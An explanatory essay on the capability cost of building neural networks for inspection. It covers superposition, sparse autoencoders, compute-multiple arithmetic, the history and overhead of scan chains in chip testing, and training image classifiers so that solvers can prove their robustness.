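# Designing neural networks to be inspectable, and what it costs in capability

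## What it means to build a network for inspection, and how the cost is measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from rules written by a programmer. Training usually scores the network only on its output, so it can become very good at a task without anyone understanding how. Most attempts to understand a network start after training, when researchers try to work out what its parts do. The alternative is to make the network inspectable by design, which means building or training it so that people or proof tools can read, check or edit certain stated parts directly, without a second model to interpret them.

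The usual worry about designing networks to be inspectable is that it makes them worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) says that interpretability is often treated as a "tax on capability", and disputes that premise. The neutral term is capability cost, which is the performance a network loses because it is designed to be inspectable, or the extra its developers pay for equal performance. Reported costs range from a small loss in performance to training expenses far above normal.

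### How a network computes

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, and of 0 when they are 1 and 4. A designer can constrain the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, or the activations, which depend on the input.

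Neurons sit side by side in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, and this vector then passes through the layers. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream:

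stream after layer ℓ = token's starting vector + everything the blocks in layers 1 to ℓ have added

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this additive structure central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. But researchers can't tell from this structure what the numbers in the residual stream mean. ReLU acts on each neuron individually, which is some reason to treat single neurons as meaningful units. Nothing acts on the individual numbers of the residual stream in this way, so a meaningful quantity there may lie along any direction.

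After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which for an ordinary language model is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a loss of log 8, about 2.08. Lower is better.

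### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is inside a quotation". Inspection would be easy if every neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons, called monosemantic, come close to this. Many others, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from a shared starting point, and the arrows are 120 degrees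 apart. To store an input, the network adds the arrows of the active features. To read a feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow and then applies ReLU.

| Active features | Raw readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. The overlap between arrows produces false readings of −½, called interference, which ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active, the network recovers both at half strength, and when all three are active, it recovers nothing. Overlapping the arrows therefore works well when features are rare enough that they seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. When features were always active, the networks kept only the most important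 ones and gave each its own dimension. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them. Networks can also compute with overlapping features. One with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features.

Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons, one for the horizontal axis and one for the vertical, and arrow A points along the horizontal. The horizontal neuron has a value of 1 for A and −½ for both B and C. The vertical neuron has a value of 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Someone who looked at either neuron alone would see it respond to unrelated features, even though the two neurons together distinguish the three features perfectly when only one is present at a time.

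Language has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues give their own names as an example. Language models have learned some of these names, though they presumably appear in far fewer than one token in a million. If models store many such features in superposition, a model with n neurons may perform like a much larger model whose features don't overlap, and forcing one feature per neuron would lose that advantage. This is the main theoretical reason to expect inspectable models to be much less capable. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, penalizing activations easily removed superposition but raised the loss.

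The same paper gives two reasons why the drop in capability might be smaller. First, developers are limited by computation rather than the number of neurons, so a network that ran only the neurons it needed for each token could have many more of them. Second, training should settle at the amount of superposition where a slight change makes no difference to the loss, so the first small reduction should barely raise the loss. Neither argument establishes how far a developer can reduce superposition before capability falls noticeably.

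Superposition also remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. If this also happens in large models, adding neurons alone will not produce readable ones, and designers will need another method.

### Interpreting a network after training

Post-hoc interpretation means explaining a network after it has been trained with no regard to explanation. The best-known tool for undoing superposition this way is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They freeze the original model, run a large body of text through it and record the activations, h, at one place. The autoencoder then learns to rewrite each h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its own loss is

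‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the dictionary activations)

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term punishes inaccuracy. The second punishes the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the model has dimensions. Researchers then look at which texts activate an entry most strongly and give it a label.

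Many entries are far easier to label than neurons, and amplifying some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct well from few parts, and nothing in its training tests whether the original model computes with those parts. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, although the common and clear ones tend to recur. The two sets of features therefore cannot both be a complete list of what the model uses. The labels can also mislead. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead, so anyone relying on the first feature would miss such cases without knowing it. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and others in which random baselines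 matched fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests.

The probe, a simpler post-hoc tool, has a related limitation. A probe is a small classifier used to predict some property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

Post-hoc work is still useful, and it has the great advantage of not affecting the model's performance. But it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model really computes and not just something that gives the same output.

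### What a design can offer an inspector

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as intrinsic, or part of the network's design, if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder that is only used to observe a frozen model fails this test. The parts must also mean something, since every neuron in an ordinary network lies on the path too.

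Madsen and colleagues have a stricter definition. The parts must lie on the path, and they must also let someone predict what an edit will do before making it. The predicted and observed changes in output must agree within a stated tolerance, and the edits must stay within the range of states that training covered. The human description of each part must be accurate, and the parts together must account for at least a stated share of the output, with the remainder reported. A model can meet this definition without every neuron being transparent, because the guarantee covers only the questions its designers specified.

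Designs differ in what they let an inspector do, and it helps to keep three abilities apart:

- A person can read a part, because it has a meaning that the person can state and check.
- A person can edit a part and predict the effect.
- A tool can prove a property, which means showing that it holds for every input in a stated set.

A design may offer one of these without the others. Madsen and colleagues describe a part labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An inspector could accurately predict the numerical effect of editing that part and still misread what it represents. Proof depends even less on reading. A tool might prove that no change below a certain size can alter how a network classifies an image, even if no human can interpret the neurons involved. Testing cannot provide such a guarantee, because tests on a finite set of inputs can show that a behaviour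 exists but never that it is absent.

Designers also choose whether to fix the meaning of a network's parts in advance or discover it later. Barez and colleagues prefer discovery for many safety purposes, because a list of concepts written beforehand will not include a failure that nobody thought of. With fixed concepts, however, the inspector knows from the start what to look for.

### Measuring the cost

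The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy or loss between an inspectable network and an ordinary one of equal size. This gap is easy to report but can easily be misread, because two networks with the same number of weights may need very different amounts of computation. A one-point gap also means little unless we know what it would take to close it.

The compute multiple is the training compute an inspectable model needs, divided by the compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses the same idea to compare training algorithms. The procedure is to train ordinary models at several compute budgets, interpolate between their losses, and find the budget at which an ordinary model would match the new model's loss. An inspectable model with a multiple of 1 needs no extra compute, while one with a multiple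 of 3 needs three times as much as an ordinary model.

The extra compute can come from two places. The model may have to see more tokens before it reaches a given loss, and each token may take longer to process. On the same hardware,

compute multiple = token multiple × time-per-token multiple

A design that needs 1.5 times as many tokens and takes 1.2 times as long to process each one has a multiple of 1.8. A paper that reports only one factor can greatly understate the total. The time per token depends on the chips as well as the mathematics. A network full of zeros needs fewer multiplications, but standard AI chips work best on dense blocks of numbers and may run it no faster.

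The multiple leaves out some costs. Extra parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training) take up memory for as long as the model is in use. Madsen and colleagues report that theirs make up 4% of an eight-billion-parameter model. Designs with fixed concepts also need labels, from people or from another model. No suitable library of concepts existed for training data on the scale Madsen and colleagues needed, so they built one with more than 33,000 entries.

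### Why small gaps in loss matter

A 2% gap in loss sounds negligible. For the model above, with its loss of 2.08, it would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 12.5% to about 12.0%. In compute it is a good deal larger, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls roughly as compute raised to the power −0.054. Round that to −0.05, and suppose that an inspectable model ends up with a loss 2% above an ordinary model's at the same budget. The ordinary model could have reached that higher loss with less compute, by a factor of

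1.02^(1/0.05) = 1.02^20 ≈ 1.5

By the same calculation, a 1% gap corresponds to about 1.2 times the compute, a 5% gap to about 2.7 times, and a 10% gap to nearly 7 times.

This conversion is rough, mainly because it ignores the loss that no amount of compute removes. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the fuller form

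L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is the floor and only the excess above it shrinks. Leaving the floor out distorts the exponent: *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that it can make the estimate too low by a factor of more than two.

An invented example shows how this affects the conversion. Suppose the true exponent is 0.1 and the floor makes up half of the current loss. A 2% gap in total loss is then a 4% gap in the excess, and 1.04^10 is again about 1.5, so the simple rule works. Later, when better training has reduced the excess to a quarter of the loss, the same 2% gap is 8% of the excess, and 1.08^10 is about 2.2. A given percentage gap in total loss therefore corresponds to a larger difference in compute as models approach the floor.

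*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that an exponent describes only the family of models that researchers measured, over the range they measured. An inspectable design may therefore have a different exponent from an ordinary one. If the two exponents are equal, the compute multiple stays the same as models grow, leaving the floor aside. But if the ordinary exponent is 0.050 and the inspectable one is 0.045, the multiple more than doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing a single pair of small models, so they need measurements at several sizes to support a claim that the multiple stays small at scale.

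## Scan chains: how chips came to be built for testing

Before building a chip, engineers can use simple arithmetic to work out much of what they will give up to make it inspectable, and decades of practice show how that tradeoff changed as chips grew. A finished chip has far more internal parts than pins, and its maker has to check whether every part works. Makers usually do this with a scan chain, extra circuitry that lets a tester set and read the chip's internal state directly. Designers resisted scan chains for years because they made chips larger and slower, but they are now so common that leaving them out takes special effort.

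### Why a chip is hard to test from its pins

A digital circuit consists of logic gates, each of which computes a simple function of 0s and 1s. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. A circuit that contains only gates is combinational, which means its outputs depend only on its present inputs. Most chips also contain flip-flops, which each store one bit and take in a new one at every tick of the chip's clock. Flip-flops make the circuit sequential, so its outputs also depend on earlier inputs.

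Manufacturing introduces defects such as broken wires or wires that touch. Nobody can list every possible defect, so engineers plan their tests around a simplified list. The standard list comes from the stuck-at fault model, in which a single line in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. A circuit with 1,000 lines has 2,000 possible such faults. Fault coverage is the percentage of listed faults that a set of tests would detect. Murray and Hayes (1996) reported in *Testing ICs* that many high-volume manufacturers believed they needed at least 99% coverage.

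Suppose the output of a NAND gate deep inside a chip is stuck at 1. To detect this, a tester must set both of the gate's inputs to 1, so that a working gate would output 0. The tester must then make the error visible at a pin. Controllability is how easily a tester can set an internal line to a chosen value, and observability is how easily a tester can determine the line's value from outside the chip.

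Flip-flops make it harder both to set a gate's inputs and to observe its output. If one input of the NAND gate comes from the top bit of a 32-bit counter that starts at zero, that input becomes 1 only after 2³¹ (more than two billion) clock ticks. The gate's output may then enter another flip-flop several steps away from any pin. Test-generation software handles such circuits by copying the circuit once for each clock tick and treating the row of copies as a single large combinational circuit. If it finds no test, it adds another copy and starts again. Murray and Hayes report that most programs of the time could generate tests for all combinational circuits in reasonable time, but that none could do so for every fault in a typical sequential circuit. The software sometimes failed to reach an internal state that the chip's designer knew how to reach easily.

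### How a scan test works

Scan design lets a tester set and read the flip-flops through a few pins. The designer puts a multiplexer, a switch with two inputs, in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode the multiplexer passes on the bit from the logic. In test mode it passes on the bit from the previous flip-flop, so the flip-flops form a shift register called the scan chain. The first flip-flop in the chain takes its bits from an input pin, and the last one sends its bits to an output pin. One extra signal controls all the multiplexers.

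The test of the NAND gate now goes as follows:

1. The tester puts the chip into test mode and shifts in a string of bits, one per clock tick, until every flip-flop holds the value that the test requires. The two flip-flops that feed the NAND gate now hold 1.
2. The tester returns the chip to normal mode and sets the ordinary input pins.
3. The clock runs for one tick, and every flip-flop captures whatever the logic sends it. The flip-flop behind the NAND gate captures 0 if the gate works and 1 if its output is stuck.
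4. The tester goes back to test mode, shifts the captured bits out and compares them with the values that software calculated from the design. The bits for the next test go in at the same time.

The counter no longer matters, because the tester can put a 1 in its top bit without counting. Every flip-flop has become nearly as accessible as a pin, and the software only has to find tests for the combinational logic in between. Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *Design for Testability (DFT)*, show the effect on a standard benchmark circuit with 2,781 gates and 179 flip-flops:

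| | Without scan | With full scan |
|---|---|---|
| Fault coverage | 70.0% | 99.1% |
| Computer time to generate tests | 5,533 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Length of the test in clock ticks | 414 | 105,662 |
| Extra gates | none | 15.7% |

The software also accounted for the last 0.9% of faults in the scanned version by establishing that no test for them exists.

The test became about 250 times as long because every set of bits has to travel through the whole chain. With f flip-flops and n test patterns, a complete test, including a check of the chain itself, takes (n + 2) × f + n + 4 ticks, or about a million for 2,000 flip-flops and 500 patterns. Designers can shorten the test by splitting the flip-flops into several chains that load in parallel. Ten equal chains would take roughly a tenth of the time, but would need more pins or a way of sharing the existing ones.

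### What scan costs

Agrawal and Bushnell count an ordinary flip-flop as ten gates and a scan flip-flop as fourteen. For a chip with g gates of combinational logic and f flip-flops,

gate overhead = 4f / (g + 10f)

A chip with 100,000 gates and 2,000 flip-flops therefore has an overhead of 8,000/120,000, or 6.7%. The benchmark circuit's overhead is more than twice as high because it has many more flip-flops for its size. The formula leaves out the chain's wiring. On a small real chip, where flip-flops made up nearly half the cell area, scan increased the total area by 16.9%, or by 11.9% when the designers optimized the layout.

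Scan also slows the chip. Each multiplexer adds about two gate delays to the path into its flip-flop. Each flip-flop also has one more connection to drive, which Agrawal and Bushnell estimate adds about 5–6% to its load. The clock period can't be shorter than the time a signal takes to get through the slowest path between two flip-flops. Suppose that path contains 20 gates with a delay of 50 picoseconds each. Leaving aside the flip-flops' own delay, a signal needs 1,000 picoseconds, so the chip can run at 1 gigahertz. With a multiplexer in the path, the signal needs 1,100 picoseconds, and the maximum falls 9%, to about 909 megahertz. This is similar to the result for the small real chip, whose clock rate fell by 13% with scan and by 9% with the better layout.

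The same multiplexer would reduce the speed of a path of only ten gates by 17%. Makers of the fastest processors therefore had the most to lose. *Defect-Based Test* (Sengupta, Kundu and colleagues, 1999) points out that high-performance designs tend to have very few gates between storage elements, so the extra delay takes up a larger share of each clock tick. These designs also have more flip-flops for a given amount of logic, which increases the area overhead.

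Murray and Hayes cite an estimate that making Intel's Pentium processor 1% larger would add $63.5 million to annual production costs. A 15% increase would add $961 million and require a new factory to keep up production.

Scan design rules also restrict what engineers may do with clocks, because a scan test works only if the tester controls every clock signal. Murray and Hayes mention clock gating, in which logic on the chip turns a clock signal on and off. Advocates of scan considered it bad practice, but designers of high-performance circuits often used it.

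### How scan became the default

*State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982) dates the first complete description of scan to 1973. The use of scan spread in the late 1970s, particularly among mainframe makers, including Sperry Univac, Nippon Electric and IBM.

IBM's version was level-sensitive scan design, or LSSD, which Ed Eichelberger proposed. Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000), in *EDA in IBM*, put its first use in 1973 and write that it quickly became the company's "methodology of choice". *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977) sets out the two ideas that LSSD combined. The first was to make a circuit's correct operation independent of the exact delays in its gates and wires. The second was to build every storage element, apart from those in memory arrays, so that it could also work as part of a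 shift register. IBM wrote software that checked each design against the LSSD rules before the chip went to manufacturing, so compliance did not depend on each designer's willingness to follow them. The 1977 paper lists testing, diagnostics and field service among the activities that LSSD would simplify. IBM had good reason to care about all three because it both built and repaired whole computers.

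Engineers knew of designs that were even easier to test. Breuer and Carlan describe a 1972 proposal by Reddy for combinational circuits in which a fixed set of at most 3n + 4 test patterns, for n inputs, would detect every stuck-at fault. These circuits needed too many gates and layers to be practical for most purposes. LSSD didn't make chips as easy to test, but it added only 5–10% overhead.

Breuer and Carlan still expected LSSD to be unusable for designs with more than a few hundred memory elements, because shifting bits through a long chain takes too long. They were wrong, because designers used many chains in parallel. In the early 2000s, designers also added compression, in which circuits on the chip expand a small amount of test data to fill many short chains. Semiconductor Engineering's *Scan Compression Is No Longer About Compression* traces the same path from scan to compression,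 and describes the adoption of scan as gradual because of arguments over area and timing. According to Pateras, in *What DFT history teaches us*, compression initially cut test time and test data by a factor of about ten.

Resistance to scan was strong in the 1980s. Pateras recalls that the average custom chip in 1988 had only around 10,000 gates, and that scan did not yet save enough test-generation effort to justify 10% more area. By the early 1990s, chips were ten times as large and scan had become a necessity. EE Times' *The history and future of scan design* (2005) adds that designers gave testing low priority, saw scan as overhead, and often preferred to test a chip by exercising its normal functions.

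Partial scan was a compromise in which the designer put only some flip-flops in the chain, usually those that break up feedback loops, since loops cause most of the difficulty for test-generation software. The *Design for Testability* slides from the University of Cincinnati reproduce results that Cheng and Agrawal published in 1990. On a chip with 5,294 gates and 318 flip-flops, scanning just 14 flip-flops raised coverage from 82.6% to 97.9% on a sample of the faults and cut test-generation time by almost three quarters. But scanning 87 flip-flops raised coverage only to 98.2%, short of the 99% that many manufacturers wanted. Partial scan also complicated the design process, and EE Times reports that it gained only limited acceptance. Design & Reuse's *Testable SoCs* attributes this to a lack of reliable algorithms.

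According to EE Times, the turning point came when synthesis tools, the software that turns a designer's description into a network of gates, began to insert scan automatically. Designers no longer had to do the work themselves, and they stopped questioning the overhead. Meanwhile, transistors became so plentiful that adding a few percent to a chip's area mattered less, and wires caused a growing share of a chip's delay, which made the multiplexer's delay less important. By 2005, some libraries of standard chip components offered only flip-flops with scan.

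The three people who wrote this account worked at Synopsys, which sold such tools, and Pateras worked at Mentor Graphics, a competitor. Both firms stood to benefit from the claim that good tools settled the argument. Murray and Hayes, who worked at General Motors and the University of Michigan, support part of that claim. In 1996 they reported that commercial tools could already check a design against the scan rules, insert the chain and generate the tests. This automation had removed much of the labour, but they also reported that scan could reduce clock speeds to unacceptable levels and take up too much area in cheap chips.

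Intel was still resisting full scan in 1999. Sengupta and colleagues, all Intel employees, called it "often too expensive" for high-performance processors. The company had long relied on tests that its engineers wrote by hand and ran at the processor's full speed. But the effort of writing them was growing exponentially with each generation of processors, and the testing machines were expensive and soon obsolete. According to an industry forecast, testing a transistor would cost more than making it within two decades. Intel therefore began to move to automatically generated tests and cheaper testers, although it looked for less expensive ways than full scan to reach a processor's internal parts. The increasing cost of testing without built-in access seems to have mattered at least as much as the drop in the cost of scan.

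### Scan today

Full scan is now the normal starting point, and engineers have to justify leaving flip-flops out of the scan chains. *Improving Power, Performance and Area with Test* (Lawrence, 2018) describes leaving some out in part of a graphics processor at the chip designer Arm. With every flip-flop in the chains, the tests covered 99.75% of stuck-at faults. Lawrence then removed about 20% of the flip-flops from the chains, choosing them so that coverage fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. This reduced the area of the standard cells by 0.92% and dynamic power (power used in switching) by 1.3%, and raised the maximum clock frequency between flip-flops by 2.09%.

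If scan added about the same area to each of the other flip-flops, full scan took up 4% to 5% of the cell area, though this is a crude extrapolation and the true figure may be higher. Lawrence learned from Arm's cell designers that they had optimized the ordinary flip-flops less thoroughly than the scan versions because so few chips used the ordinary ones. This removed part of the advantage of leaving scan out.

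Scan chains are also used after a chip leaves the factory. Intel's In-Field Scan, available on recent Xeon server processors, lets data-centre operators run scan tests on processors already in service. A test takes less than 200 milliseconds per core, while the other cores keep working. The tests are meant to find parts that have failed over time. The Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* describes these failures as problems that a processor's usual error-checking codes miss.

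The access that helps a tester can also help an attacker. A chip that encrypts data holds secret values in its flip-flops while it works. Someone who switches it into test mode at the right moment may be able to shift those values out and use them to recover the key. *AI-Driven Security in Streaming Scan Networks (SSN) for Design-for-Test (DFT)* (2025) warns of such attacks, and of the theft of chip designs, as scan chains become easier to access. Manufacturers therefore have to control who can use the test mode.

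### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Scan gives testers access to a chip's internal state. Developers of a neural network already have this kind of access, since they can record or overwrite any activation without adding anything to the network, but they struggle to know what the values mean. A chip's designer gives each flip-flop a specific role, such as holding the top bit of a counter, so the bit a tester reads already has a meaning. Training doesn't assign neurons roles in this way, and superposition can spread one feature over many neurons.

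A scan test also requires a complete description of the circuit, which software uses to calculate the correct bits that the tester compares with the captured ones in the last step. According to NASA's guide to custom chips for spacecraft, a stuck-at test can confirm that a counter has eight registers wired according to the schematic, but not that the schematic describes a counter that overflows at the right number. Engineers need functional tests to check that, and the design tools of the time could not generate them automatically.

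A trained network has no schematic. Its weights are the only complete description of what it computes, so there are no correct internal values to compare with the ones it produces. The nearest equivalent of a scan test is checking that the weights were copied without errors, but developers rarely worry about that. They want to know whether training produced the right computation. For a chip, that would mean checking whether the design is right, which scan tests were not meant to do.

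Fault coverage has no direct counterpart in neural networks either. A figure of 99% makes sense for a chip because the stuck-at model supplies a finite list of faults. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a network's reasoning can go wrong. Even in chips, most real defects do not behave like stuck-at faults, according to Sengupta and colleagues. Intel's engineers used stuck-at coverage to decide when they had written enough tests, and counted on those tests to catch other defects too. High coverage was useful evidence of thorough testing, but it did not guarantee that a chip had no defects.

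The overhead of scan is also easier to predict. Designers add scan to a circuit they have already verified, and in normal mode the circuit computes the same results, only somewhat more slowly. They can therefore estimate the overhead by counting gates and flip-flops. Most inspectable networks get their readable parts from a constraint applied during training, and the constraint changes what the network learns. Developers have to train the network to find out what capability they have lost, and the result may not hold at another size.

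Chipmakers and neural network developers also have different incentives. A chipmaker whose products are expensive to test pays for the extra engineering and testing machines itself, and it bears much of the cost of scrapping or replacing faulty parts. According to the Cincinnati slides, a designer who leaves testability out pays less now and more later. A neural network's developer also pays for inspectability up front, but when the network makes a mistake that inspection would have caught, much of the harm may fall on its users or on people who never chose to use it. An inspectable network design could therefore fail to spread even if its overhead were as low as scan's, because the developer who pays for it might see little of the benefit.

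## Image classifiers trained so that a solver can prove they are robust

Scan chains work because chip designers plan for testing before the chip is built. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues applied similar thinking to neural networks in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). They trained image classifiers so that software could more easily prove the classifiers were robust. The software needs an exact statement of what to prove and a network simple enough to check.

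### What the solver proves

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it pick the wrong one. The property to prove is that no such change exists around a given image x:

for every image x′ in which each pixel value differs from x by at most ε, the correct label scores higher than every other label

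On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 means that each value can change by up to 8 steps in either direction. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it is impossible to test every allowed version of it, as there can be up to 17^3,072 of them, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

An attack program can search the allowed alterations of an image for one that the network mislabels. The common PGD (projected gradient descent) attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. A mislabeled image shows that the network is not robust there, but when an attack finds none, a stronger one might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of test images for which the network is robust. Provable accuracy, which later papers call certified accuracy, is the share for which a solver completes a proof of robustness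 within a set time, so it is a lower limit. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly.

### Why ordinary networks resist proof

Without ReLUs, every score would be a weighted sum of pixel values, and a solver could find the worst case quickly with linear programming. A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive (the ReLU is "on") and zero otherwise (it is "off"). If it stays on or stays off for every allowed image, the solver can replace it with its input or with zero, and the problem remains linear. If it is on for some allowed images and off for others, the solver may have to treat the two cases separately. Ten such ReLUs can give up to 1,024 cases, and 20 can give more than a million. Katz and others proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

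The solver finds out which ReLUs are undecided by computing the range of each one's input. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, whose weighted sum is 2. If each input can change by up to ε, the sum can change by up to 3ε. With ε = 0.5, the sum lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the ReLU is always on. With ε = 1, it lies between −1 and 5, so the ReLU is undecided.

These ranges get looser in deeper layers if the solver calculates them by interval arithmetic, which uses only the highest and lowest value of each input. Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input z between 0 and 1 and two neurons that compute z + 2 and 2 − z. Their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 because it treats the two neurons as varying independently. The extra width builds up from layer to layer and makes some ReLUs look undecided when they are not.

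Solvers rarely have to go through every case, because they can drop a whole branch once its ranges prove that the correct label wins. Even so, the search can still take too long. Xiao and colleagues trained a small network to resist attacks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The network withstood PGD on 95% of the test images, but it had about 1,518 undecided ReLUs per image. Given an hour per image, their solver proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100.

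### Training the network for the solver

Xiao and colleagues first added a penalty on the total size of the weights (ℓ1 regularization), which pushes many of them towards zero, and then set every weight smaller than 0.001 to exactly zero. This weight sparsity leaves the solver with fewer variables. They also removed ReLUs that were on, or off, for fewer than 10% of the training images. OpenAI later used far more extreme weight sparsity to make networks readable for people.

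Their main contribution was a penalty on undecided ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u,

penalty = −tanh(1 + u × l)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When u and l have the same sign, the ReLU is decided, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. When the signs differ, the penalty rises towards +1 as the product becomes more negative. The neuron above gets −0.99 with ε = 0.5 and almost exactly +1 with ε = 1. Multiplying the signs of u and l would identify undecided ReLUs more simply, but the result jumps from one value to another, so training would have no slope to follow.

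The MNIST results with ε = 0.1 show the effect of each step:

| Training (each row adds a step) | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Undecided ReLUs per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on weight size | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 seconds |
| Removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 seconds |
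| Removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalty on undecided ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 seconds |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of an hour each, while the other rows cover all 10,000, with a limit of two minutes each. Most of the speedup came from the penalty on weight size, a standard technique. The new penalty made the solver another 13 times faster, and the improvement ranged from 4 to 13 times across the three values of ε that the researchers tried on MNIST. In the last row, the solver reached a definite answer on all but about five images.

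Together, the steps lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which meant about 1.6 times as many mistakes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell so little because most networks have more capacity than they need.

The new penalty reduced clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8/255, it raised provable accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. Without the penalty, the true share of robust images lay somewhere between 7.1%, the share proved robust, and 31.3%, the share that withstood the attacks. With it, the share lay between 20.3% and 22.7%. The penalty greatly narrowed the range, but it may also have made the network less robust.

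### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

Later methods base training on calculated ranges. In interval bound propagation, the training program takes an image and its allowed changes and calculates a range of values for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the label scores. It then computes the loss with the correct label at its lowest score and every other label at its highest, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss, so reducing it makes robustness easier to prove.

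Tighter ranges ought to work better, but in practice they train worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to optimize. Interval training on its own sacrifices a lot of clean accuracy. The best recent methods therefore mix two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on an attacked image + α × worst-case interval loss

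Lowering α raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy until α reaches a certain value, below which the solver can prove robustness on far fewer images.

Two methods from 2026 train a network to imitate a teacher, which is another network already trained to resist attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, while Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's output probabilities. For ε = 2/255, the teacher that Melis and colleagues used withstood a strong set of attacks on 72% of CIFAR-10 test images. But a leading solver, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten, so networks still need to be trained for proof even though solvers have improved.

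The table compares CIFAR-10 results. The last row describes networks from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the competition.

| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
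| Penalty on undecided ReLUs, 2018 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 40.5% | 20.3% |
| Interval training alone, 2025 benchmark | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Mixed loss, 2025 benchmark | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Teacher's features, 2026 | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Teacher's outputs, 2026 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
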